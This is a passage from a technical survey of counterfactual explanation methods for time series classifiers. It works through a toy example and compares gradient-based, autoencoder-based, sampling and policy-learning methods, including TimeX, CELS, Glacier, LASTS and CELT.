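In the worked example, the input has a probability of B of 0.047, and the derivative of that probability with respect to each of steps 3 to 5 is 0.045. With $y'=1$ and the L1 distance, the prediction term pushes each of these steps upwards with a force of $2\lambda \times 0.953 \times 0.045$, or $0.086\lambda$. Once a value leaves its original position, the L1 term pulls it back with a force of 1. The series therefore does not change at $\lambda = 1$, or at any $\lambda$ below about 11.6.

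At $\lambda = 20$ the net upward force is 0.72. With $\eta = 0.5$, one step raises each of the three values by 0.36 and gives

$$x' = (0,0,1.36,1.36,1.36,0,0,0)$$

with a probability of B of 0.13. The other five steps have a derivative of zero and stay where they are. Smaller steps from there reach the boundary when the three values have risen by 1 each, at $(0,0,2,2,2,0,0,0)$. The L1 distance is 3 and the L2 distance is 1.73, and any further rise gives class B. If the optimiser keeps running at $\lambda = 20$, it continues to a total change of about 4.6 and a probability of 0.83, because the extra probability still outweighs the extra distance. Stopping as soon as the class changes keeps the counterfactual close.

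The starting point also matters. In the example, at $\lambda = 8$, an optimiser that starts from $x$ gets stuck there with a loss of 7.3, although a series with a total change of 3.9 has a loss of 4.6. The 2017 paper therefore starts from several random series and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### What the distance term can and cannot do

The 2017 paper recommends an L1 distance that divides each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of that variable, the typical distance of the training values from their median:

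$$d(x,x') = \sum_{t} \frac{\lvert x_t - x'_t\rvert}{\text{MAD}_t}$$

The penalty for a change is then smaller at time steps where the training series vary a lot. The formula fails at any step where more than half of the training series share one value, because the MAD there is zero.

The paper shows how the choice of distance affects counterfactuals for a small network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, coded 0 or 1. With an unscaled squared L2 distance, the optimiser changed the grade average and race code of all five students and gave race impossible values such as 0.3 and −1.0. With the weighted L1 distance, it left all five grade averages unchanged, but race still took fractional values until the researchers forced it to be 0 or 1. The equivalent of these impossible values in a time series is a voltage that no electrode would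 record. In a second example, on diabetes risk, the researchers capped each variable at its range in the training data. The same cap works for series and keeps each value possible, but it does not make the curve realistic.

L1 tends to leave most values unchanged, which is useful in a table. In a series, though, it does not distinguish a spike from a smooth rise. Putting the whole rise into step 4 gives $(0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0)$, which also lies on the boundary at an L1 distance of 3, so which one the user sees depends on the optimiser's starting point. The smooth rise has the smaller L2 distance, 1.73 against 3, but only because L2 is lower when the change is spread evenly. If the classifier summed steps 1, 4 and 8, the L2 solution would be three isolated bumps.

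On real series the changes often spread thinly over many time steps, as in the GunPoint example, and Schlegel and Seidl find such results hard to interpret. The most direct remedy is to penalise jumps between neighbouring changes. Kan and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Sulem and colleagues with a smoothness term in its loss. In its simplest form such a term is

$$\sum_{t}\,(\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)^2, \qquad \delta = x'-x$$

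which is 2 for the smooth rise and 18 for the spike. This penalises roughness but contains no information about what class B looks like. TimeX, CELS and the soft-DTW method take that information from the training data.

### TimeX: a pull towards the class average

Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi (2022), in *On the Mining of Time Series Data Counterfactual Explanations using Barycenters*, proposed TimeX, which adds a third term to the Wachter loss. Sanz Rodríguez (2024), in *Subsequence-based counterfactual explanations for time series*, reimplemented the method and gives its steps. TimeX first sorts the training series by the class that the classifier assigns to them. It then computes the DTW barycentre $b$ of the target class, the kind of aligned average that the blending version of Native Guide uses. The loss is

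$$L = \big(f_B(x')-y'\big)^2 + \lVert x-x'\rVert_1 + \beta\,\lVert x'-b\rVert$$

where $\beta$ weights the pull towards the average. If $n$ were the only series in class B, $b$ would equal $n$. The smooth rise is then 2.24 from the average in L2 and the spike 3.32, so the new term breaks the tie that L1 leaves.

TimeX also lets the optimiser change only one segment of the series. It uses a saliency map, which scores the importance of each time step, to find the most important segment. This segment is initially 1% of the series long. If the class does not change or the target probability stays too low, TimeX enlarges the segment and tries again. The result has one changed stretch, as in Native Guide, but with optimised values instead of copied ones.

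The average is a sensible target if the class has one typical shape, but if class B contains both single-peaked and double-peaked heartbeats, their average may resemble neither.

Sanz Rodríguez ran TimeX on five UCR datasets (CBF, Chinatown, ECG200, GunPoint and Coffee) and found very low validity and very long running times. He tested his own reimplementation for a bachelor's thesis, so the failures may be due to the code as much as to the method.

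### CELS, Info-CELS and M-CELS: learning what to blend

CELS, a 2023 method from the group that proposed AB-CF, returns to the nearest unlike neighbour but uses gradients to decide how much of it to take at each step. It learns a mask $\theta$ with one value between 0 and 1 per time step, and blends:

$$x'_t = (1-\theta_t)\,x_t + \theta_t\,n_t$$

A mask value of 0 keeps the input and 1 copies the neighbour. Every value of $x'$ therefore lies between the input and the neighbour, so Native Guide's limit on distance holds here too. As *Info-CELS* sets it out, the loss has three parts:

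$$L = \lambda\,\big(1-f_B(x')\big) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(\theta_t-\theta_{t+1})^2$$

The prediction loss falls as the target class becomes more probable. The budget loss keeps the mask small, and the smoothness loss keeps neighbouring mask values similar. The search starts from a random mask and runs Adam for up to 1,000 iterations, setting mask values below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1.

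On the toy input with $\lambda = 1$, this loss has its minimum near

$$\theta = (0,\ 0.12,\ 0.75,\ 0.95,\ 0.75,\ 0.12,\ 0,\ 0)$$

which gives a probability of B of 0.87. The smoothness loss has spread the mask to steps 2 and 6, which do not affect the classifier at all. CELS cleans this up at the end. It sets every mask value above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, then rebuilds the series. With a threshold of 0.5 the toy result becomes $(0,0,3,3,3,0,0,0)$, which changes three points instead of five.

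The same rounding can undo the change of class. Suppose the search ends with mask values of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45 on steps 3 to 5. The blended series sums to 6.6, so the classifier returns B. Rounding keeps only the change at step 3, which lowers the sum to 5. The classifier then returns A, so the series the user receives is not a counterfactual.

*Info-CELS* differs from CELS only in dropping the rounding and returning the blended series. The paper compares the two on seven UCR datasets with one convolutional network. CELS changed the class for between 50% of inputs (BirdChicken) and 82% (ECG200), and for 71% on CBF. Info-CELS changed it for every input on all seven, and its counterfactuals had fewer abrupt jumps. The paper also ran three outlier detectors on seven datasets. In 15 of the 21 comparisons, the detector flagged a smaller share of Info-CELS's counterfactuals than of CELS's, and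 in the other six the shares were equal. On CBF, the one-class SVM flagged 75% for CELS and 38% for Info-CELS.

Info-CELS has lower sparsity than CELS, meaning it leaves fewer points unchanged, because small mask values now stay in the result. Part of CELS's advantage, though, comes from series that changed too little to flip the class. The default $\lambda$ of 1 also changes the series more than necessary. On the Coffee dataset, validity reached 100% at $\lambda = 0.3$, and raising $\lambda$ beyond that mainly increased the target probability and the L1 distance.

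*M-CELS* extends CELS to several channels by giving each channel its own mask value at every time step. It averages the budget and smoothness losses over the channels. Because no part of the loss links channels at the same time step, it can break correlations between sensors, as CoMTE can. It also keeps a version of the threshold, setting mask values of 0.5 or less to 0 and leaving larger ones unchanged.

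The *M-CELS* experiments used the same seven UEA datasets as AB-CF. M-CELS had the highest average target probability of four methods and left the most points unchanged. Only a Wachter-style baseline had a lower L1 distance, but that baseline's average target probability was below 50%. The paper calls M-CELS model-agnostic, explaining that any other deep learning model could replace the network. This is narrower than the label suggests, because the optimiser needs gradients from the model it explains.

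### Soft-DTW: aligning with real members of the target class

*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (March 2026) also pulls the counterfactual towards the target class, but compares it with individual training series using DTW, and this requires a precise definition. To compare series $x$ and $y$, DTW considers every alignment path $P$ that starts at the pair of first steps and ends at the pair of last steps, advancing by one step in $x$, in $y$ or in both at each move. It returns the cost of the cheapest path:

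$$\text{DTW}(x,y)=\min_{P}\ \sum_{(i,j)\in P}(x_i-y_j)^2$$

The series $(0,0,2,2,2,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,2,2,2,0,0)$ contain the same plateau, one step later in the second. Their squared L2 distance, which compares them position by position, is 8. DTW pairs one early zero in the first series with two in the second, which lines up the plateaus and gives a distance of 0.

The minimum causes trouble for an optimiser, because DTW has no derivative where two paths tie for cheapest. Soft-DTW replaces it with a smooth version that counts all paths and gives the cheap ones more weight. If $c(P)$ is the cost of a path,

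$$\text{DTW}^{\gamma}(x,y) = -\gamma\,\log \sum_{P} e^{-c(P)/\gamma}$$

With two paths of cost 1 and no others, this gives 0.31 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.93 at $\gamma = 0.1$. As $\gamma$ approaches 0 the result approaches ordinary DTW. The paper sets $\gamma = 1$ and minimises

$$L = \frac{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2}{NT} + \frac{\lVert x'-x\rVert_1}{NT} + \lambda\left[\max\big(0,\ \tau - f_B(x')\big) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{Y} \text{DTW}^{\gamma}(x',Y)\right]$$

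where $Y$ runs over the $k = 10$ training series of the target class nearest to the input, and $\lambda = 1$. The prediction loss becomes zero once the target probability reaches $\tau$. The DTW loss does not, so the series keeps moving towards its ten neighbours after the class has changed.

The experiment covered six univariate datasets and two multivariate ones (Cricket and Epilepsy). The classifier, a one-dimensional convolutional network with three blocks, reached 78% accuracy on Earthquakes and at least 96% on the other datasets. The comparison methods were M-CELS and Glacier. Glacier searches an autoencoder's compressed space and was tested only on the univariate datasets.

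| Dataset | Validity, soft-DTW | Validity, M-CELS | Validity, Glacier | L1, soft-DTW | L1, M-CELS | L1, Glacier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 1.000 | 0.226 | 0.360 | 9.871 | 1.500 | 4.062 |
| TwoLeadECG | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.233 | 1.446 | 0.245 | 0.484 |
| GunPoint | 0.975 | 0.425 | 0.000 | 4.478 | 0.129 | 0.639 |
| Earthquakes | 1.000 | 0.174 | 0.000 | 48.985 | 6.765 | 8.528 |
| Coffee | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.455 | 5.979 | 0.527 | 9.182 |
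| ItalyPowerDemand | 1.000 | 0.466 | 0.023 | 0.869 | 0.178 | 0.307 |
| Cricket | 1.000 | 0.194 | – | 475.900 | 54.403 | – |
| Epilepsy | 1.000 | 0.272 | – | 68.130 | 14.807 | – |

On CBF, the soft-DTW method changed the class every time, compared with 36% for Glacier and 22.6% for M-CELS, but its L1 distance was 9.871, compared with 4.062 and 1.500. The averages for Glacier and M-CELS look better than they should because they must include failures, which tend to lie close to the input. Glacier, for example, has an L1 distance of 0.639 on GunPoint, where none of its series changed class. Coffee and TwoLeadECG allow a fairer comparison because M-CELS succeeded on all or nearly all inputs there. Its L1 distance was about a sixth of the soft-DTW method's on TwoLeadECG and less than a tenth on Coffee.

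Part of the gap probably comes from the loss. The two distance terms are averages over all points, while the soft-DTW term is a sum along a path, so it grows with the length of the series and can easily outweigh them when the series is long.

M-CELS did poorly on Cricket and Epilepsy, although both datasets were in its own, favourable evaluation. One likely cause is that the earlier evaluation used a different network and reported average target probabilities instead of the share of series whose class changed. Another is the threshold that *M-CELS* kept and *Info-CELS* removed. Tuning may also have helped the soft-DTW method, since the researchers chose $\lambda$ and $k$ on CBF, TwoLeadECG and GunPoint, which are also in the final comparison, and ran the other methods with their authors' recommended settings. However, its validity was just as high on the five datasets not used for tuning.

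The evidence on plausibility is good but less uniform than the paper claims. The paper reports that the new method has the lowest DTW distance to the target class on every dataset, but its table gives 0.775 for the new method on Earthquakes and 0.288 for M-CELS. The plots are more persuasive. In CBF, whose classes are three shapes called cylinder, bell and funnel, the new method turned one shape into another, while M-CELS and Glacier kept the original shape and added small disturbances.

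The paper reports two limits of the method. If the target class contains several distinct shapes, the ten neighbours may pull the series towards different ones. The computation needed for soft-DTW also grows with the square of the series length. A Cricket series has 1,197 steps, so one comparison fills a grid of about 1.4 million cells, and each iteration makes ten comparisons.

### Where gradients fail

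When the classifier is a forest of decision trees, the gradient step contains only the distance term, so the series stays identical to the input unless the method estimates a gradient from the classifier's outputs.

A differentiable classifier can have the same problem when it is very confident. Suppose the toy classifier computed $\sigma(10(s-6))$ instead of $\sigma(s-6)$. It would assign every series to the same class, but the derivative at the input would fall from 0.045 to about $10^{-12}$. Overcoming the L1 penalty would then take a $\lambda$ of more than 500 billion. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the score by a constant before the sigmoid. A temperature of 10 restores the original derivative and leaves the boundary where it was. tscf-eval's *Counterfactuals Module* sets the temperature automatically for its gradient methods. It advises raising the temperature by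 hand if a method returns the input unchanged, which can happen with ROCKET, a classifier that applies thousands of random convolutions and then a linear rule.

The third failure is harder to notice because the search succeeds. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier return the wrong class. DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that alters the class. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes this as "a counterfactual by a different name" and notes that the two searches can use the same algorithms.

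Long series are especially vulnerable. If a classifier summed 1,000 steps instead of three and still needed the sum to rise by 3 to reach the boundary, raising every step by 0.003 would be enough. On a z-normalised series that is 0.3% of a standard deviation, too small to see on a plot. The L2 distance would be only 0.095, so an L2 penalty would favour this solution. The 2017 paper suggests that such changes work because they move the input slightly outside the space of real data, and concludes that counterfactuals for images and similar data need further research before anyone can rely on them. The warning also applies to time series, which have many strongly related values too.

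### What the closest counterfactual is good for

The plain Wachter method is useful because the closest counterfactual locates the decision boundary. In the toy example it raises steps 3, 4 and 5 equally and leaves the others unchanged, which correctly shows that the classifier weights those three steps equally and ignores the rest. It also shows that the input is 1.73 away from a different class. Native Guide's result, $(0,0,3,3,1,0,0,0)$, is 2.83 away and doesn't show that step 5 matters. The soft-DTW method instead shows what this series would look like as a typical member of class B.

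The 2017 paper supports this view with an argument from philosophy. A counterfactual statement about a classifier describes only what the classifier would return, so it can be true even if the changed input could never occur. An engineer testing a heartbeat classifier should want to know that an invisible change alters its output, and a plausibility term would hide that weakness. But a cardiologist asking which feature of a beat led to the classification learns little from the same result. The paper also holds that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important as being near the input.

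Even for the engineer, the distance from a gradient method is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The optimiser can settle in a local minimum, as it did at $\lambda = 8$, and a closer counterfactual may exist that no restart found.

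## Searching in the compressed space of an autoencoder

The gradient methods can set every time step to any value, so nothing stops them from finding a jagged or invisible change. An autoencoder narrows the choice before the search begins. It consists of two neural networks: an encoder $E$, which compresses a series into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder $D$, which rebuilds the series from the code. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt series match the originals as closely as possible:

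$$\min_{E,D}\ \sum_i \lVert x_i - D(E(x_i))\rVert_2^2$$

The latent space is the set of possible codes. The methods in this section change the code and let the decoder turn it back into a series. (Some evolutionary methods use an autoencoder only to score how realistic a candidate looks.)

### Encoding, editing and decoding

For the worked example, suppose the code is a single number $z$ and the decoder computes

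$$D(z) = z\cdot(0,\tfrac13,1,1,1,\tfrac13,0,0)$$

The encoder outputs the mean of steps 3 to 5. The neighbour $n = (0,1,3,3,3,1,0,0)$ has code 3, which the decoder maps back to $n$ exactly. The input $x$ has code 1, which the decoder maps to $(0,\tfrac13,1,1,1,\tfrac13,0,0)$, with small shoulders at steps 2 and 6 that $x$ does not have.

The search raises $z$ from 1 and passes each decoded series to the classifier. Steps 3 to 5 of the decoded series sum to $3z$, so the class flips at $z=2$, where the series is $(0,\tfrac23,2,2,2,\tfrac23,0,0)$. The table compares this series with the closest counterfactual from the Wachter method and with the unmodified neighbour.

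| Candidate | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Points changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter method, $(0,0,2,2,2,0,0,0)$ | 3 | 1.73 | 1 | 3 of 8 |
| Edited code, $z=2$ | 4.33 | 1.97 | 1 | 5 of 8 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour $n$ | 8 | 3.74 | 2 | 5 of 8 |

The classifier does not use steps 2 and 6, but the decoder changes them anyway because it has learned that a high plateau comes with high shoulders. Although this adds 1.33 to the L1 distance, it gives the curve the shape of a real class B series at a smaller height.

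Decoded series tend to look real because the decoder can produce only a narrow range of curves. The spike $(0,0,1,4,1,0,0,0)$ satisfied the Wachter method as well as the plateau did, but no value of $z$ decodes to it. For a series of 500 steps and a code of 32 numbers, the search covers 32 dimensions instead of 500, and the decoder has been trained to reproduce real series.

This holds only near the codes of the training series. Here $z=-2$ decodes to an upside-down plateau and $z=50$ to a plateau 50 units high, and neither resembles the data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) reduces this problem by adding a training term that packs the codes closely around zero, so codes between those of real series also decode sensibly.

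### LatentCF++: gradient steps on the code

Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, tried the simplest version of this search on images and loan applications. They encode the input, follow the gradient of the squared gap between the target probability and 0.5, and decode the result. The chain rule carries the classifier's gradient back through the decoder to the code:

$$\frac{\partial f_B}{\partial z} = \sum_t \frac{\partial f_B}{\partial x'_t}\,\frac{\partial D_t}{\partial z}$$

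At $z=1$, each of steps 3 to 5 contributes 0.045 and the other five contribute nothing, so the derivative is 0.136. The loss contains no distance term, so the result stays near the input only because the search starts from the input's code and stops at the boundary.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested Latent-CF on images, changing handwritten fours into nines and the reverse. Gradient descent on the pixels changed 96.9% of them, while Latent-CF changed 29.7%. Apart from its own VAE variant, Latent-CF scored best for resembling real digits, but it was only slightly ahead of a loss with the weighted L1 distance of the Wachter method (0.1326 against 0.1314). The VAE did about as well as the plain autoencoder. They attribute the sparse changes to the black border around every digit, which an autoencoder would not be expected to alter. Most time series have no such constant region, so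 this sparsity does not carry over to them.

LatentCF++, a 2021 adaptation to time series from a group at Stockholm University, fixes two weaknesses of the search. First, plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, which is small when the classifier is confident. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.001, its first step moves the code by only 0.00012. LatentCF++ uses Adam instead, whose first step is about 0.001 whatever the size of the gradient. Second, a search that stops when the loss is small may end before the class changes. At $z=1.99$ the loss is only 0.00006, but the probability of B is 0.4925, so the class is still A. LatentCF++ also checks that the probability has crossed the boundary.

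The 2021 experiment covered 40 two-class datasets from the UCR archive. With a convolutional autoencoder, LatentCF++ changed the predicted class for 99.2% of inputs on average. The original algorithm with the same kind of network did so for less than 20%, as did gradient descent on the series itself. LatentCF++ used Adam and the other two did not, so the gap is better evidence of the optimiser's effect than of the latent space's.

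The Euclidean distance between input and counterfactual depended heavily on the autoencoder. On the 20 datasets with more than 500 series, it averaged 0.39 with the convolutional autoencoder and 2.54 with one built from LSTM layers, which process a series step by step. The LSTM autoencoder also had the highest reconstruction error on most datasets, so much of its distance probably came from poor reconstruction.

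One variant combines the encoder, decoder and classifier in a single network, so the classifier takes the code as its input. This shortens the gradient's path, but the method can no longer explain an existing classifier. Its counterfactuals also fell short of the decision boundary on average. CounTS, which Schlegel and Seidl list among the latent-space methods, likewise makes its predictions with its own generative model.

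### Glacier: choosing where the changes go

Glacier is the successor to LatentCF++ from the same group. Wang, Samsten and colleagues (2024), in *Glacier*, add a term that makes changes cheap at some time steps and expensive at others. The method comes in two versions, one that searches the code of an autoencoder and one, called NoAE, that searches the series directly. According to tscf-eval's *Source code for tscf_eval.counterfactuals.glacier*, the loss balances a prediction margin against proximity. A simple loss of this kind for one channel is

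$$L = w\,\big(f_B(x')-\tau\big)^2 + (1-w)\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,\lvert x'_t-x_t\rvert$$

where $\tau$ is the probability to aim for and $c_t$ is the price of a change at step $t$. Wang and colleagues set both $w$ and $\tau$ to 0.5 and compare four ways of choosing the prices:

- unconstrained, which lets the whole series change freely;
- uniform, which discourages changes everywhere;
- example-specific, which favours changes in the segments that matter for this input;
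- global, which favours the same time steps for every input.

The example-specific penalties come from LIMESegment, which perturbs segments of the input and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. LIMESegment needs only these outputs, but the search that follows needs gradients.

In the worked example, LIMESegment should find that only steps 3 to 5 matter. Changes there would then carry no penalty ($c_t=0$), while changes elsewhere would carry a penalty of $c_t=1$. The NoAE version can then leave steps 2 and 6 unchanged, but the autoencoder version can't, because its one-number code ties these shoulders to the plateau. The penalties can guide a search through codes only to the extent that the decoder can change steps separately.

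The proximity term can also stop the search before the class changes. The squared margin is flat at the decision boundary, but the distance term still pulls the search back towards the input, so the minimum of the loss lies on the original class's side. With example-specific step weights, the toy search settles at $z=1.92$, where the probability of B is 0.44. With uniform step weights, it stays at $z=1$. Raising $\tau$ or $w$ would help, and Wang and colleagues varied both on the TwoLeadECG dataset. Stopping early may be one reason why Glacier failed to change the class of any GunPoint series in the soft-DTW comparison.

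Wang and colleagues' main experiment used 40 two-class univariate datasets from the UCR archive, with 24 to 2,709 time steps per series. The classifier was an LSTM-FCN, a network that combines convolutions with an LSTM. They explained 50 test series per dataset and compared Glacier with Native Guide and two older methods, one for random shapelet forests (decision trees that test for short typical subsequences) and one for nearest-neighbour classifiers. They report that Glacier beat all three on proximity and on compactness, a measure of how few time points change, and that its validity was comparable to the best competitor's. The constrained variants performed well, but gains on one score came with losses on another.

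Two features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from this result. The two older methods work only with their own type of classifier, so their distances are measured to a different model's decision boundary. Native Guide is the only competitor that can explain the same network. The experiment also used cross-validation, with 80% of the data for training, instead of the archive's fixed splits. The fixed split of TwoLeadECG has 23 training series and 1,139 test series, whereas an 80/20 split gives about 930 training series, a far better basis for an autoencoder.

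Wang and colleagues call Glacier model-agnostic, but both versions use gradient search. Like M-CELS, it works with any differentiable classifier. Schlegel and Seidl list it for univariate and multivariate series, but the 40 datasets are all univariate. Extremum, a Stockholm University project that offers Glacier in a web tool, says it is particularly suited to two-class problems.

### LASTS: sampling around the code

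LASTS, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches through codes without using gradients. It samples codes around the input's code, decodes them into time series and runs the classifier on the results. It works with any type of classifier because it uses only the classifier's predictions.

In the example, suppose the method first draws values of $z$ within 0.5 of the input's code, between 0.5 and 1.5. The classifier assigns all the decoded series to A, so the method widens the range to 1.5 on either side, from −0.5 to 2.5. About one draw in six now lands above 2, and the classifier assigns the decoded series to B. The lowest of these draws gives the closest counterfactual, and more draws just above 2 can refine it.

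Sampling gets much harder as the code gets longer. If the code had 32 numbers, with a flat boundary at the same distance and uniform draws from a ball of the same radius, only about one draw in 160,000 would land beyond the boundary. A sampling method therefore needs either a very short code, which rebuilds series less accurately, or a search that concentrates on promising directions.

Kan and colleagues describe LASTS as returning exemplars, which are generated series in the same class as the input; counter-exemplars, which are generated series in another class; and rules based on shapelets, short subsequences typical of one class. *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence based Explainer* presents the rules as logical conditions on the subsequences that a series must or must not contain. In the example, a rule might be "class B if the series contains a plateau higher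 than 2". The reader can see from such a rule which part of the counterfactual matters. This is unclear from the decoded curve alone, because its shoulders have moved too.

### CELT: one segment at a time

*Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* presented CELT at the AISTATS conference in May 2026. CELT tackles the spread of changes by designing the latent space for the task. An ordinary autoencoder learns codes that rebuild the series well, without regard to class. CELT trains its codes so that series of the desired class form clusters and all other series lie away from them. The structure of the latent space then provides the direction in which to edit a code, so the method does not need the classifier's gradient to find it and can cover non-differentiable classifiers.

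The codes also preserve position, so an edit can change one segment of the series without affecting the others. To generate a counterfactual, CELT searches for the fewest segments to edit.

Suppose, for illustration, that the toy series has two segments, steps 1 to 4 and steps 5 to 8, each with a code of its own. Moving the first segment's code to that of the class B series $n$ gives

$$x' = (0,1,3,3,1,0,0,0)$$

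Steps 3 to 5 sum to 7, so the classifier returns B. Only 3 of the 8 points changed, compared with 5 for the one-number code, but the L1 distance is larger (5 against 4.33) because the edit turns the segment into a typical B segment. A reader can see that the second half of the series was not needed.

CELT also handles one-class models, which learn from examples of a single class and flag everything else. For example, a factory may have thousands of recordings of a healthy machine and almost none of a broken one. With "healthy" as the desired class, the counterfactual shows how a flagged recording would have to differ to be classified as healthy. Methods that copy from a nearest unlike neighbour can also do this, since healthy recordings are plentiful, but they cannot explain how a healthy recording would have to change to be flagged. Yamaguchi, Kaji, Matsue and Shingaki tested CELT on UCR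 datasets. The clusters in its structured latent space depend on the desired class, so explaining a change to a different class probably requires retraining.

### Learning a policy instead of searching

All of these methods start a new search for each input. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network once to propose edited codes, then produces each counterfactual in a single pass. The same group earlier proposed AB-CF and CELS.

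They treat the problem as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The version here is a contextual bandit, meaning that each decision stands alone and the reward comes immediately. A pre-trained autoencoder stays fixed throughout, as does the classifier. Four parts make up the decision:

- The state is the code $z$ of the input, the class $y_M$ that the classifier gives it, and the target class $y_T$.
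- The action is a new code $z'$, which the decoder turns into the candidate $x' = D(z')$.
- The reward $R$ is 1 if the classifier assigns $x'$ to $y_T$, and 0 otherwise.
- The actor is the network $\mu$ that chooses the action, so $z' = \mu(z, y_M, y_T)$.

The reward alone cannot train the actor. In the example, moving $z'$ from 1 to 1.1 leaves the reward at 0 and moving it from 2.1 to 2.2 leaves it at 1, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump. A second network, the critic $Q$, therefore learns to predict the reward from the state and the action:

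$$L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(z,y_M,y_T,z') - R)^2\big]$$

Suppose the method has tried the codes 1.2, 1.7, 2.3 and 2.8 and received the rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1. The critic fits a smooth curve through these points that rises around 2, and the actor follows its slope towards higher rewards. The curve is a differentiable stand-in for the classifier, built entirely from class labels.

The actor's loss combines the critic's estimate with a proximity penalty:

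$$L_{\text{actor}} = -\,Q(z,y_M,y_T,z') + \lambda_p\left(\beta\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_1 + \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2\right)$$

with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda_p = 1$. The penalty's gradient runs through the decoder, which the user owns, and not through the classifier.

Training repeats the following steps 50,000 times:

1. Draw a training series and a target class, query the classifier for the series' current class, and encode the series.
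2. Let the actor propose a new code, add a little random noise so that the method tries nearby alternatives, and clip each number to lie between −1 and 1. Early in training the proposals are entirely random.
3. Decode the result, query the classifier and record the reward.
4. Store the state, the action and the reward in a replay buffer, a memory of past attempts.
5. At regular intervals, draw a batch from the buffer, update the critic on it, and then update the actor.

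The published formula for the actor's loss sums the distances over time steps, which would not work with these settings. In the example, moving from $z'=1$ to $z'=2$ raises the penalty from 0.56 to 6.06, while the reward can add at most 1, so the actor would get a lower loss by not changing the class. If the distances are averaged over the eight time steps, the penalty rises by only 0.69 and changing the class lowers the loss. The high validity in the experiments suggests that the software uses averages.

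Li and colleagues tested the method on 13 univariate UCR datasets against the Wachter method, TimeX, Info-CELS and the autoencoder version of Glacier. For each dataset they tried codes of 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers and kept the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error. The method's mean and median validity across datasets were both 0.95, with most values between 0.8 and 1. TimeX and Info-CELS often reached almost 1 but fell below 0.7 on some datasets, and Glacier fell to zero on some, so the policy's advantage is its consistency. On average, it still fails to find a valid counterfactual for about one input in twenty, and it has no fallback such as Native Guide's full neighbour.

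The method's strongest results are for plausibility. Li and colleagues report outlier scores, where lower means more typical. The policy's mean score was about 0.15 under the Isolation Forest and close to zero under the Local Outlier Factor and the one-class SVM. No dataset scored above 0.35 under any of the three. The other methods' Isolation Forest scores ranged from 0 to 1. As with Native Guide, the detectors and the method learned from the same training series, which favours a method whose decoder can produce little that doesn't resemble those series.

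A drawback of the policy is that its counterfactuals had higher L1 and L2 distances than those of Info-CELS, TimeX and the Wachter method, because the decoder spreads each edit over many time steps. On L-infinity distance, the policy did worse than the Wachter method, about as well as TimeX and Info-CELS, and much better than Glacier, so its changes are broad but contain no extreme spikes. The GunPoint plots are consistent with this, since the policy's curves keep the rise and fall of the moving hand. Small irregularities remain, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the autoencoder.

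When the policy was trained without the replay buffer, validity ranged from 0.5 to 0.99 instead of 0.8 to 1, although the median was slightly higher. The outlier scores of the valid counterfactuals became clearly worse and more variable. Replaying past attempts seems to matter more for keeping the counterfactuals realistic than for changing the predicted class.

The 13 datasets are not very varied, since four are versions of GunPoint, two are recordings of car engines (FordA and FordB), and all have two classes. With two classes, the target is always the other class, so the experiment did not test whether one actor can learn to reach several targets. The method's advantage in running time grows with the number of series to explain.

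### Diffusion models as generators

A diffusion model, like an autoencoder, can supply realistic series. In training, a fixed procedure adds noise to real examples in many small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse these steps. It can then start from pure noise and produce new examples that resemble the data.

For this to produce counterfactuals, the classifier has to influence the denoising. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 paper on retinal images, adds the classifier's gradient at each step to move the image towards the target class. The diffusion model keeps the image realistic, because a classifier cannot generate realistic images by itself. Like Latent-CF, the approach needs gradients, but it does not have to compress the data into a short code.

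*CausalConceptTS* (Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2024) uses diffusion models to estimate how much a predefined segment of a time series, such as one part of a heartbeat, contributes to its classification. It estimates what the series would have looked like with that segment replaced, then compares the classifier's outputs on the two series, which requires no gradient. These counterfactuals need not change the class, whereas Glacier and CELT look for an edit that does. The paper does not test class-changing counterfactuals, so its results do not show whether diffusion would give better ones than an autoencoder does.

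### Needing an autoencoder and needing gradients are separate questions

LatentCF++ needs both an autoencoder and the classifier's gradients, but a method can need either one without the other. The methods described so far fill all four combinations:

| | Needs the classifier's gradients | Needs only its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | Wachter method with Adam, TimeX, M-CELS, Glacier (NoAE) | CoMTE, AB-CF, DiscoX |
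| Autoencoder or other learned latent space | Latent-CF, LatentCF++, Glacier | LASTS, CELT, policy learning |

Training an autoencoder requires enough series but no access to the classifier's internals, whereas computing gradients requires that access. A hospital that buys a closed classifier but owns a large archive of heartbeats can therefore use LASTS or the policy method but not LatentCF++. Someone who has the full network but only 20 recordings can compute gradients but has too little data to train an autoencoder.

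### Where the autoencoder gets in the way

Every decoded series includes the autoencoder's reconstruction error. In the example, the decoded $x$ is already at an L1 distance of 0.67 from the real $x$ before the search changes the code. The error is larger for unusual inputs. The spike $(0,0,1,4.3,1,0,0,0)$ gets the code 2.1, which decodes to a plateau with shoulders at an L1 distance of 5.8 from the spike. A rare feature of a heartbeat can disappear in the same way, and the reader may mistake this for part of the explanation. Reconstruction can even change the class on its own, so it helps to query the classifier on $D(E(x))$ before the search starts.

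A simple repair is to apply only the edit to the original series:

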